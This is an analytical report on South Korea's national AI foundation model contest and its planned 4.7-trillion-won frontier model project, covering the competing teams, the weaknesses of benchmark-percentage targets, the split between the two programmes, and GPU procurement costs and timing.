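They also report an improvement of 83.9 percentage points on tests of long documents and of agent tasks, in which a model carries out several steps by itself. This looks like a mistake, because a gain that large on a 100-point scale would require A.X K1 to have scored about 16 or less. An increase of 83.9 per cent seems more likely.

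A.X K1 and A.X K2 are probably mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks and a routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. This design lets a developer build a very large model without using every parameter for each token. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) cites research on how to scale these models efficiently. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cites the same research and a method for spreading tokens evenly over the experts, which is needed only in this design. Both reports also cite Qwen3, Alibaba's open model, and KoBALT, a test of advanced Korean.

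LG AI Research's entry is K-EXAONE, which it made much larger between the rounds. Lim Woo-hyung, the laboratory's co-head, said that small models would not close the gap to the big foreign companies, and conceded that LG's gains since the first round might look modest as a result. He called the larger model a technical test that LG had to pass through to reach a frontier-class model. That may be right, but LG led by a wide margin in January and was in a close race in August, so the larger model had not yet helped it in the contest. LG now wants to turn K-EXAONE into an expert model for professional work.

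Motif's entry, Motif 3, is perhaps the most independent of the group. The company developed its own architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and kernels (the low-level code that runs on the chips). Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists all four. This goes well beyond what the from-scratch rule requires, and Ryu noted that Motif did it with a small research staff.

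Upstage has concentrated on getting its model used. It connected the model to the web portal Daum and to a platform called Timely, and the evaluators praised the company for using processors from the Korean chip company FuriosaAI. It plans to add more Asian languages next. SK Telecom supplied A.X K1 for defence use, at least a first case of the security role the government now has in mind for a stronger model.

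In 2025, NC AI set out to build a language model for industry with about 200 billion parameters, and to derive a second model from it for images and other kinds of data.

### What the contest achieved and what it cost

Bae cites Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* as evidence of progress. The index counts eight "notable" Korean models for 2025, which puts South Korea third after the United States and China. This ranking is weak evidence of the contest's effect, because the teams had less than five months of state support in 2025 and several had been building models for years.

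Ryu told a conference in September that Artificial Analysis had certified Korea as third in the world (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 방향 여러 의견 있어…중요한 시기 실기하지 않을 것*). This is better evidence because it came after two rounds, although third place can be far behind second.

Minister Bae wrote at the end of September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, and that the contest's next goal should be models that people choose to work with, not just ones that score a few more points on a benchmark. An unnamed industry official told Nam that the contest had enlarged the pool of Korean AI talent. That is plausible and may be the contest's most lasting result, but nobody seems to have measured it.

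The contest has been cheap compared with the frontier project. The ministry put the rent for 1,000 GPUs over six months at about 40 billion won per team, so the third round costs about 120 billion won for three teams. Adding the 44 billion won for data in 2025 brings the total to about 164 billion won, or 3.5 per cent of what the state plans to put into the frontier project. The full cost is higher because it also includes the chips for the first two rounds and the researchers Upstage hired abroad.

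Elimination also put the companies' reputations at risk. The same industry official said there had been worries from the start that people would take it as proof of weak technology. Naver Cloud and NC AI's refusal to risk a second defeat is consistent with those worries. The ministry's habit of withholding the losers' scores suggests that it knew of the danger, but it had little to offer them afterwards. When asked in August about help for Motif, Ryu said that the company could apply to other government programmes but that special measures would not be appropriate.

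Several academics thought that this wasted what the losers had learned. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University argued that what happened to the eliminated teams over the next six months would show whether the government really meant to build up an industry. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wanted the state to treat the losers' abilities as a national resource. Both made these comments in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026). Bae has since moved closer to their view, writing that the question should now be how to develop more of the candidates rather than whom to eliminate.

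### The rest of the schedule

The third round began in September 2026. The two teams that the ministry picks in February are to receive support until the end of 2027, 이 reported after the October briefing. The ministry has not yet decided what form that support will take.

Some reports still give the end of 2026 as the date for the final choice. That date comes from the January plan, when Ryu expected to finish the second evaluation in June or July. The result came in mid-August, after Motif's late start. *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026), published the same day, put the final choice in early 2027.

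The ministry had not fixed the criteria for the third evaluation by early October. Kim Kyung-man wants a "moving target" that the ministry and the companies would adjust as the field changes, because agents, difficult reasoning and coding became more important during the second evaluation. This keeps the tests up to date, but the teams have been training their models without fully knowing what the tests will cover.

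The academics mostly asked for clearer rules. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using foreign indexes only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 per cent of the points, since otherwise Korea would spend its budget climbing a foreign leaderboard. The Artificial Analysis index counted for 25 per cent in August, so the ministry is already within that range. Lee also proposed a bigger change, which was to measure usability by response time, running cost and results in real workplaces rather than a panel's impressions.

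An objection could still delay the selection. In January the companies had ten days to object, and in August the ministry gave itself fifteen more days to decide. If the same periods apply and the losing team objects, the two finalists may not be confirmed until mid-March.

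## What counts as a frontier model, and how far Korean models are from it

No official threshold defines a frontier model, and coverage of the project tends to conflate three targets with different thresholds.

| Target | Where it comes from | Ryu's view on 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best American models | What the word "frontier" suggests | Unrealistic |
| Come close to the top Chinese open models | Ryu's briefing on the frontier project | Possible, if private investors match the state's money |
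| Reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the latest global models from the past six months | The national foundation model contest | Too vague |

The target relative to Chinese models is slightly below parity, because the Korean verb Ryu used means to rank just behind something. In 안's transcript, Ryu also spoke of China's open models and its top models as if they were the same. They may differ, because a Chinese company can keep its best model closed.

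Ryu wanted a target that would convince the public the money had been worth spending. The ministry does not seem to have published one by 3 December. In mid-November Eom Yeol, who heads its AI policy office, said the government and industry agreed on bolder investment but were still discussing what to support and how, according to 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which the contest used in August, allows a rough comparison of the targets. Eom gave the best American model 63 points and the best Chinese one 60, and the American and Korean figures in the same speech match the index of 26 August 2026. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that on 26 October Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55 and came fourth overall, three points behind the best American model. Ninety-five per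 cent of the American score was 59.9 in August and 55.1 in October, so the best Chinese model was almost exactly at that level on both dates.

So on this index, the target Ryu preferred was nearly the same as the one Ryu called vague. Nam quotes Ryu as promising "a higher goal" for the new project, but the main increase is in the budget. The overlap also explains some of the confusion in the industry, and 이 reports that it fed suspicion that the ministry was quietly winding up the contest.

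The two targets are the same only if the Chinese one means the best Chinese model of any kind, and it is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight. In July its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 57 points, 93 per cent of the American leader's 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). But GLM-5.2, a prominent Chinese open model, scored 34 on a later version of Artificial Analysis' index, 64 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's 53. Until the ministry names a model, the Chinese target could fall almost anywhere between these percentages.

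### Why a percentage of a score misleads

A model's percentage depends heavily on the choice of tests. The Korea Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 LG's K-EXAONE averaged 72 points on the thirteen benchmarks in the contest's first round but scored 32 on the Intelligence Index.

Upstage's Solar Pro 4 is a more extreme case. Opper's *Solar Pro 4*, which republishes data from Artificial Analysis, gives the model's scores as 89 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model has to complete tasks through a computer's command line. Since no model can score more than 100 per cent, Solar Pro 4 has at least 89 per cent of the performance of any current or future rival on the first test, but 0 per cent of the performance of any model that completes at least one task on the second.

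A ratio of scores also needs a scale with a true zero, which parts of the index lack. AA-Briefcase, the test with the joint largest weight, gives models simulated business projects and assigns each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Artificial Analysis converts a rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Solar Pro 4 has a rating of 1,093, and Motif 3 has 992 according to Opper's *Motif 3*. By this formula, Motif 3's score is 83 per cent of Solar Pro 4's. Without the subtraction, it would be 91 per cent.

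Harder tests distort the ratio for the whole index in much the same way. Between version 4.1.1 in August and version 4.3 in September, Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 66 points to 53, and Motif 3 fell from 47 to 33.6 (the 33.6 may come from 4.3.2, a small revision). Because both scores fell by about 13 points, the gap barely changed, from 19 points to 19.4, but Motif 3 went from 71 per cent of Fable 5.1's score to 63 per cent.

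Then there is the reference model, which keeps changing. Two dates within a week of each other, on the same version of the index, are enough to show the effect:

- On 26 August 2026 the leader was Claude Opus 5 with 63 points, so the 95 per cent mark was 59.9. Motif 3, with 47 points, had reached 75 per cent.
- On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) published a score of 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. The mark rose to 62.7, and Motif 3 dropped to 71 per cent.

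A Korean model with 60 points would have met the target on the first date and missed it on the second.

The six-month window also leaves open which model is the reference. At the contest's final evaluation in mid-February 2027, the window will reach back to mid-August 2026, so it will include both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about ten weeks apart. On what appears to be version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5.1 at 50, while Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. The mark would therefore be 47.5 or 61.8, depending on which model the ministry chose.

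The ministry may never have calculated such a percentage. Motif's 11.9 points out of 25 in the August evaluation are close to a quarter of its index score, and the four-team average fits the same ratio. The ministry seems to have scaled the raw scores without comparing them with the leaders' scores.

The contest's moving target makes sense in principle, since the frontier itself moves. 

A developer about to receive 4.7 trillion won needs to know which rival models count, which tests apply and on what date the ministry will compare them. A target set as a fixed number of points would be no better than one set as a percentage, because Artificial Analysis changed its index at least six times between June and November.

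### The gap in points

The August scores allow the best comparison because they cover the four Korean models from the contest's second round and their main rivals on essentially the same version of the index.

| Model | Country | Score | Date in 2026 | Points behind Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 63 | 26 August | 0 |
| Best Chinese model, as cited by Eom | China | 60 | Probably late August | 3 |
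| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | China | 53 each | 17 August | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 52 | 17 August | 11 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 47 | 26 August | 16 |
| MiniMax-M3 | China | 45 | 12 August | 18 |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | 42 | 26 August | 21 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 35 | 26 August | 28 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 31 | 26 August | 32 |

The Korean scores come from Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026), which misidentifies the leading American model as Claude Opus 4.6. The DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen scores come from Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), and MiniMax's from Artificial Analysis (2026).

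The best Korean model, Motif's, was 16 points behind the United States and 13 behind China. That model is no longer in the contest, and the best of the three that remain was 21 points behind the United States and 18 behind China.

Minister Bae has attributed the gap partly to size, but the August scores do not support this very well. Korean models have roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters and the foreign frontier models several trillion, according to Kim (2026), in *AAII*. Yet Motif 3, with 314 billion parameters, scored higher than both A.X K2, with about 690 billion, and K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion. Qwen 3.8 scored higher than all three with only 27 billion, few enough for Willison to run it on a laptop. Size may matter more at the very top, or for abilities that the index covers badly, but it does not explain the gap between the Korean models and the Chinese ones just above them.

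The third-place world ranking that Ryu cited in September is based on these results. Ha Jung-woo, the former presidential secretary, said that Korea ranked second, ahead of the United States, counting only open-weight models. But the frontier project is supposed to narrow the gap between Korean models and the frontier, rather than improve Korea's rank.

Scores from different versions of the index are a poor guide to progress. At the end of December 2025, the best Korean model had 45 points and the leaders had 73, according to AJP's *Naver's new AI model ranks second among Korean models in global benchmark*. The firm replaced many of the tests over the next eight months, so the fall in the gap from 28 points to 16 is not reliable evidence that Korean models were catching up. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, stores each version's scores separately for this reason.

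LG's models show how misleading such a comparison can be. The much larger successor to K-EXAONE improved on it by about nine points, scoring 31 in August, while the original scores 22 on the same version, as Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K-EXAONE* shows. But the original had scored 32 in January, so comparing the January and August scores would suggest no improvement. By October the original's score had fallen to an estimated 14 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE*, although the model had not changed.

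### The gap since August

By late October the gap had probably widened. The American leader had 58 points on 26 October and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, while Motif 3's last score on the preceding tests was 33.6. If these scores come from the same version of the tests, the best Korean model was about 24 points behind the United States and 21 behind China. They probably do, because Artificial Analysis was still publishing version 4.3.2 on 24 October, but it had moved to version 5 by 1 November and may have switched by the 26th.

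Most of the change came from new American and Chinese models, not from the harder tests. Fable 5.1 already led Motif 3 by 19 points on 1 September, and that lead barely changed on the newer tests. The top model in late October was another five points ahead of Fable 5.1.

Korean models are closer to some Chinese open models. GLM-5.2 was six points ahead of Motif 3 in August, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* lists it at 34 on version 4.3 of the index, almost level with Motif's 33.6. If the ministry picked GLM-5.2 as its Chinese reference, Korea would have reached the target before spending anything. That would be absurd, which is a good reason to name the reference model before the tender closes.

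The November figures are worse for Korea but less complete. Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 5 with 65 points, and Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4* gives the Upstage model 14, apparently on the same version. Solar Pro 4 therefore trails by 51 points, with 22 per cent of the leader's score. Motif 3 has no version 5 score, so the best Korean model's gap is unknown, though probably somewhat smaller.

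Korea's third place is also less secure than it was. In August, no model from outside the United States and China had beaten either Motif 3 or Solar Pro 4. At the start of November, according to Raschka, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, had 26 points on version 5, well above Solar Pro 4. Motif 3 might still be ahead of Mistral's model if Artificial Analysis tested it again. On 18 November, Eom was still presenting the August scores of 63, 60 and 47, which make the gap look smaller than any later figures do.

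### The gap in months

OpenAI's o3 can be used to express the gap in time, because it was at the frontier on a known date and also has a score on the August tests. In early June 2025 it was level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top of the field, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025). Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4 vs. o3* gives o3 an estimated 31 points, compared with 42 for Solar Pro 4 in August 2026.

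K-EXAONE 2.0 also had 31 points that August, so LG was about fourteen months behind the frontier, or slightly more because o3 came out before June. Upstage and Motif were closer, but this comparison cannot show by how much. The estimate relies on one old model whose score is uncertain. Even so, a lag of more than a year is hard to reconcile with a target based on only the previous six months.

### What the index leaves out

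The index is mainly in English. Artificial Analysis tests Korean separately in a multilingual index, with about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. Such a test can measure Korean comprehension, but it is weak evidence of how well a model drafts a contract in Korean or follows Korean administrative rules, where a domestic developer might have an advantage.

That advantage may not be large. About 91 per cent of the Koreans who used AI apps in October used ChatGPT, according to market figures that 안 cites from Eom's talk. App use is a crude measure, but most of these users evidently find ChatGPT's Korean good enough to use.

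The Artificial Analysis index now covers agent work. Artificial Analysis shifted the index toward such tasks in June, and by my count of the published weights, they make up 60 per cent of the score in version 5.

Solar Pro 4 scores zero on two command-line tests that together account for a quarter of the index, which lowers its overall score sharply. The tasks are still artificial. In AA-Briefcase, a model works without internet access and cannot ask the user anything, and AutomationBench uses simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A Korean ministry's document system would pose different problems.

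A model can also be stronger in one field than its general index score suggests. 박 reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index in October, completing 57 per cent of the tasks. The shock over Claude Mythos was about its cybersecurity ability, so a project with a national security purpose could reasonably have a separate target for this.

The index also excludes price. In August, Upstage charged $1.20 per million output tokens for Solar Pro 4, while DeepSeek charged $0.28 for V4 Flash, which scored ten points higher. A Korean model that caught up on the index but kept that price difference would still be hard to sell to a company free to choose any model.

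## Two separate programmes from 2027

From 2027 the science ministry intends to run two programmes for Korean AI models in parallel. The frontier project will aim for the top of the international field and receive nearly all the funding. The national foundation model contest will run to its planned end, while its models come into use in manufacturing, finance, medicine and public services. Minister Bae calls the two programmes the twin pillars of Korea's AI strategy, according to 김 (2026), *배경훈 "독파모·프런티어 AI 함께 간다"…韓 AI 전략 '두 축'*.

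| | National foundation model contest | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Models that industry and public bodies choose to use; the 95 per cent target also stands | A model just behind the top Chinese open models; exact target not set |
| Public money | About 160 billion won for GPUs in 2027 (estimate) | About 4.7 trillion won |
| GPUs | About 1,000 per team | 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class |
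| Form of support | Grant | Equity investment, with private money alongside |
| Participants | Three teams, two from February 2027 | Not yet chosen; open to companies outside the contest |
| End date | End of 2027 | None announced |

The 160 billion won figure assumes that the ministry keeps paying the August price of 40 billion won per team for six months' rent. The teams' third-round package also includes 10 billion won to buy copyrighted works jointly, 3 to 5 billion won a year to prepare data and 2 billion won a year to recruit researchers abroad. These figures come from the August column by Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob (이).

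The ministry has described the split in two ways. At the 2 October briefing, Vice Minister Ryu spoke of one programme dividing. Its technical goal would "evolve" toward frontier models, and industrial use would get its own track, Jie (2026) reports in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*. The ministry's written explanation that night instead presented two separate programmes. According to 안, Ryu also told reporters that both efforts aim for an independent Korean model but differ in ambition and in how the state supplies the resources. So far the ministry has distinguished the programmes' funding and procedures more clearly than their aims.

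### The first plan gave the work to the finalists

On 23 October Bae told parliament that the ministry had first considered having the contest's two finalists build the frontier model. The contest supplies about 1,000 GPUs per company, while the frontier project would supply more than 10,000, and Bae said the ministry feared being accused of favouring particular companies. It therefore decided to choose the developer through a new call for applications and to buy shares instead of giving a grant, 서 reports.

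Bae did not date these decisions, but other reports narrow down the timing. Ryu told 이 and other reporters that the ministry began to review the contest after the Claude Mythos preview in April and consulted companies and experts until mid-June. By 2 July the press had reported that the government would spend 5 trillion won of extra tax revenue from the chip industry on an independent AI model and 10,000 GPUs. 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요* (2026) reports that the ministry replied that nothing was settled but agreed that resources had to be concentrated. By 8 September officials were talking about equity, and Ryu announced the open competition on 2 October.

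The July figures are close to those in the September budget. The ministry seems to have decided the project's size early and later changed who would receive the money and on what terms.

The new procedure addresses only part of the complaint about favouritism. Any company can now apply, and the state gets shares in return for its money. But a single developer could still receive all 10,000 GPUs, which is at least as concentrated as giving them to two finalists. Park Jeong-ha, the opposition lawmaker, objected to this at the same hearing, warning that so large a company could become an exclusive privilege for one group.

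The change helps the companies that lost or never entered. Under the first plan, Naver Cloud, Kakao and Motif Technologies would have had no chance at the frontier funding, although Motif had the highest Korean score on the international index in August. If the aim is the strongest possible model, letting Motif and Naver compete is a good reason for a new competition, and perhaps a better one than the fear of criticism Bae cited.

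### Doubts about the contest in late September

The companies learned of the change from the newspapers in the last days of September, when reports appeared that the ministry was reviewing the whole contest, including whether to hold the final evaluation. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) put the sum already spent on the contest at 200 billion won.

The ministry first replied that it "fully recognizes the need to concentrate financial support" on top-tier models and that it had not decided whether to end the contest, Nam reported. The three remaining teams had started the third round that month. Overnight on 29 September, Bae wrote on Facebook that the contest would continue and that the ministry would complete the third evaluation as planned. Three days later, Ryu said, "We will select two. That is certain."

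Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, criticised the explanation that the field had changed. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the ministry designed the contest, and that "what was lacking was our strategy". Ryu replied that the ministry had called the contest a game with a moving target from the beginning, and that AI had then changed faster than anyone expected. Ryu added that a government that changes a policy has to be able to show that events justify the change.

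Han is right about the pace of progress. The contest's target referred to the latest global models, so its designers must have expected those models to improve. They had less reason to expect that the most capable model would go only to vetted institutions, so this part of the ministry's explanation is more convincing.

### What the finalists may do

Under the original plan, each of the two finalists would receive 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. According to Nam, Ryu said this plan remains in place and that the finalists can choose between joining the frontier project and adapting their models for particular industries. In 안's transcript of the same briefing, however, Ryu was still considering whether to support them as first planned or in some other way. In a statement that night, the ministry promised to go ahead with the planned fourth round of support. The finalists can therefore expect support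 until the end of 2027, and the best estimate of the amount is 1,000 GPUs each.

A finalist that wants to join the frontier project has to apply and win a place like any other applicant. The ministry has not said whether a finalist that succeeds would also keep its 1,000 GPUs from the contest.

The decision is harder because the call for applications is due before the contest's final evaluation, so all three teams must decide whether to bid before they know which two are the finalists. An AI industry figure who had judged the contest said the companies were bound to be confused. The team that comes third would lose its place in the contest but could still bid for a programme with ten times as many chips.

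Ryu accepts that the two finalists, which will have spent about eighteen months in a state programme, have expectations the ministry ought to respect. But Ryu insists that concern for two companies must not distort how the whole budget is allocated, and asks how a bonus for them could be fair to an outsider with better technology. Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of infrastructure policy, likewise wants the structure that uses the money most effectively, regardless of who took part in the contest.

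A bonus in the tender seems unlikely to satisfy both principles. If it is small, it will rarely change the result, and the finalists will gain little from it. If it is large, it will matter mainly when an outsider has made the better bid, which is the distortion Ryu wants to avoid. The ministry could meet its obligations to the finalists at a lower cost, around 160 billion won, by giving them everything the contest promised and then judging all bids for the 4.7 trillion won on the same terms. It could still treat the contest's results as evidence of what a company can do, without owing the finalists an advantage because of them.

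### Whether two programmes are better than one

Bae argues that the programmes should be separate because most industrial users do not need the largest model. He wrote in the Facebook post that they need one fitted to their field "after considering cost, speed, security and specialization". He told parliament on 6 October that the frontier project is for problems that nobody could solve before and for threats to cybersecurity.

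With two programmes, the ministry could reward performance on international indexes separately from practical usefulness, which the single set of points in August did not allow. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a model works on its own records at a price it can afford, and it can learn little about either from a high score on an international index.

The funding can also differ, because support for industry can be spread in modest amounts across many companies, while a frontier model needs the chips in one place. Bae wants to extend the industry support to start-ups and small firms that make specialised AI, now that the state has more GPUs to hand out. In a column, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University also gave five reasons for keeping both programmes and responded to critics who would use American or Chinese models instead.

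Lee Seong-yeob disagrees. The contest was already supposed to produce a world-class model, so in his August column he warned that a parallel programme could duplicate its goals and support. He proposed a single project in which the contest would grow into the frontier effort. In October he told The Korea Times that companies and public institutions would probably choose a frontier-level Korean model once one existed, and that the ministry would then be continuing the contest "just to comply with the policy".

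Companies' current behaviour gives this prediction mixed support. Bae himself complains that many Korean workplaces run Chinese open-weight models even though stronger American ones are for sale, which suggests that price and control often matter more than a small advantage in ability. But the frontier developer could release smaller, cheaper versions of its model that would compete directly with the contest's models. That depends first on the project succeeding, and then on the terms of release.

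The dates weaken Lee's objection to the contest in its present form. Work on the frontier model should start in March 2027 and support for the contest's finalists ends that December, so the two programmes overlap for about ten months. The frontier model may not be ready by then. Lee's objection is stronger against any funding the ministry might give the contest's models after 2027.

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, is more worried about vague goals. Choi said that the contest also began as an attempt to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". In Choi's view, the government should say what the new project is meant to achieve and how long it will take, consider upgrading the existing models, and avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

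The ministry should be able to avoid paying twice for data if it negotiates licences that cover both programmes, and the contest's data budget is tiny compared with the frontier project's. Researchers are scarcer, and a company with one strong team cannot put all of it on a frontier model and also rebuild its existing model for banks and factories. If both finalists joined the frontier project, few people might be left for the industrial work that is supposed to justify continuing the contest. The ministry wants the contest's technology and talent to feed into the frontier project, but it has not explained how this would work.

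The prize has also lost much of its standing since fifteen applicants competed in 2025, when a place in the contest was the main award in Korean AI policy. The finalists will now receive a tenth as many chips as the frontier developer, and the chips will be older. The companies had risked the stigma of elimination, which Ryu has acknowledged, to enter the contest.

The frontier project has not yet offered them a clear replacement. 유 (2026) wrote in mid-October that companies could not tell what they would gain from joining (*4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*). The industry official who spoke to Nam wanted the ministry to link the two programmes "by any means", because the teams had already committed significant resources to the contest.

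On balance, the case for separation is reasonable, but the ministry has not yet fully acted on it. As long as the contest keeps its 95 per cent target, its teams have a reason to chase the same leading models as the frontier project. The two programmes will serve different purposes if the rules for the third evaluation give more weight to cost and workplace results.

### Two other schemes

The government runs two more AI schemes that are easy to confuse with these. "AI for All" is the free public service that must run at least half on Korean models, but it does not fund the training of a new one. It starts with general chatbots and is to add agents connected to government systems. A user might ask which state subsidies are available, and the agent would find the necessary documents and eventually help with the application.

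Six consortia took part in August, when the government planned to choose two or three, support them with 512 B200 GPUs and pay for a nationwide service from 2027. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will launch their services on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Bae promises that the services will match the quality of foreign ones. Of the three lead companies, only SK Telecom also leads a team in the frontier model contest.

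The other scheme is the government's cybersecurity model, a specialised tool rather than a model for general use. Its purpose overlaps with that of the frontier project, which Bae justifies partly by cyber threats.

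## Putting chips, data and talent behind one developer

The national foundation model contest divides the state's chips among several teams, while the frontier project would put them behind one developer. That developer may turn out to be a group of companies. Vice Minister Ryu told 이 that the ministry was still considering which company would act as the anchor and how others might join it. Either way, the case for concentration rests on four claims:

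1. Training a model near the frontier takes a minimum number of chips.
2. If the state divides its chips, every team stays below that minimum.
3. Companies that compete with one another can pool what they know.
4. The state can tell in advance which developer will succeed.

Officials' arguments have mainly concerned chips. They have said much less about how rivals would share knowledge or how the state would identify the best developer, and their claims on these two points have weaker support.

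### How many chips are enough

More chips shorten training. Roughly,

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

so a developer with a tenth of the chips needs about ten times as long to train the same model. Suppose a run takes 90 days on all 10,000 of the GPUs that the ministry wants to buy. Dividing them equally would lengthen it as follows:

| Developers | GPUs each | Length of the same run |
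|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 90 days |
| 2 | 5,000 | 180 days |
| 3 | 3,333 | 270 days |
| 10 | 1,000 | 900 days |

A 900-day training run is too long when the best models change every few months, which supports Ryu's view that about 1,000 GPUs per company is too few. A 180-day run is slow but workable. Dividing the chips slows developers somewhat more than the table shows, because they also use chips for trial runs, and two rival teams would repeat many of each other's experiments.

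The tenfold increase in Ryu's comparison, from 1,000 GPUs to 10,000, comes partly from reducing the number of developers. The contest's two finalists would have about 2,000 GPUs between them in 2027, so giving 10,000 to one developer multiplies the total by five and halves the number of recipients. If the ministry split the new chips between two developers, each would still have five times as many as a finalist.

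Vera Rubin chips also train models up to six times as fast as Blackwell, the previous Nvidia generation, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*. The contest's B200 chips are Blackwell chips. Most of the project's gain in computing power would therefore come from the number and type of chips bought, and only a factor of two from choosing a single recipient.

Evidence also suggests that the minimum was once much lower. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, among the best open models when it was released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which are slower than B200s. The leading models of 2026 have probably needed far more computing power, so V3 does not show that 1,000 GPUs would be enough now. But its example makes it hard to name a fixed minimum, and the ministry does not seem to have published one. Without one, nobody can say whether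 5,000 Vera Rubins would fall short.

### What 385 million won per GPU buys

The budgeted 385 million won per GPU is far more than the ministry paid on average in the two previous years. Those earlier averages come from 최 (2026), *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*.

| Year | GPUs | Budget (won) | Average per GPU (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13,000 of older types | 1.5 trillion | 115 million |
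| 2026 | 2,016 Vera Rubins and 7,688 B300s | 2.08 trillion | 214 million |
| 2027 | About 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class | 3.85 trillion | 385 million |

The ministry attributed part of the 2026 increase to higher memory and storage prices. The change of chip can explain most of the rest. If a Vera Rubin also cost 385 million won in the 2026 purchase, a B300 would have cost about 170 million. That difference is plausible between two chip generations, so the state is not necessarily paying more for the same product.

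The budgeted price per GPU almost certainly covers more than the chip. Under the existing programme, cloud companies use state money to buy the GPUs, install them in their data centres and run the service. Nvidia's main Vera Rubin product is a rack the size of a large refrigerator, with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors connected to work as one computer. At the budgeted price, 72 GPUs come to 27.7 billion won, or about $20.5 million. Part of that should pay for networks, storage, cooling and installation. The published budget does not break down the price, and it is unclear whether the price includes electricity.

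Rental rates give a rough check on the purchase price. The ministry pays about 40 million won to rent one GPU for a contest team for six months, or 80 million a year. Buying a Vera Rubin therefore costs as much as renting one of the older chips for nearly five years. If the new chip is six times as fast, buying the computing power of one older chip costs about 64 million won, less than one year's rent. If it is only three times as fast, buying would still pay for itself in about nineteen months of steady use, before running costs.

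Who owns the chips matters more than their price. In the existing programme, cloud companies buy and operate the chips, but the frontier money is an equity investment, so the developer might buy them itself. If cloud companies held the chips under contract to the state, the ministry could give them to someone else if the developer failed. It would be harder for the ministry to recover them from a company in which it was only one shareholder.

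### When the chips could arrive

Nvidia's output should not be the main obstacle. The company announced on 1 December 2026 that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. South Korea wants 139 racks, about four days of production, but it still has to wait behind other customers. Dell alone had $95 billion of unfilled orders for AI servers at the end of July, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 엔비디아 베라 루빈 서버 경쟁 막 올랐다…韓도 도입 채비*.

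Installation takes longer. On 8 June, the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for the 2026 purchase. Naver Cloud and Samsung SDS are each installing 1,008 Vera Rubins and plan to start offering them in stages from the first half of 2027, about seven to twelve months after selection. If the ministry chose suppliers in February 2027 and they worked at the same pace, the new chips would enter service between September 2027 and February 2028.

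The developer can still start in March, using older GPUs. The ministry plans to use 7,000 GPUs it already has, add 8,000 leased ones and then bring in the Vera Rubins, according to 장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*. The older chips would be useful for experiments, preparing data and training smaller models. If the lead developer got all 7,000 at the start, it would have seven times as many GPUs as a contest finalist. A final training run that needs all the new chips probably could not start before the autumn.

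### Where to put them

The ministry does not seem to have named a site, but floor area is the smaller problem. Naver Cloud can fit its 1,008 Vera Rubin GPUs into 45 *pyeong* (about 149 square metres) at its Sejong data centre (강, 2026, *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다*). At that density, 10,000 GPUs would need about 1,500 square metres.

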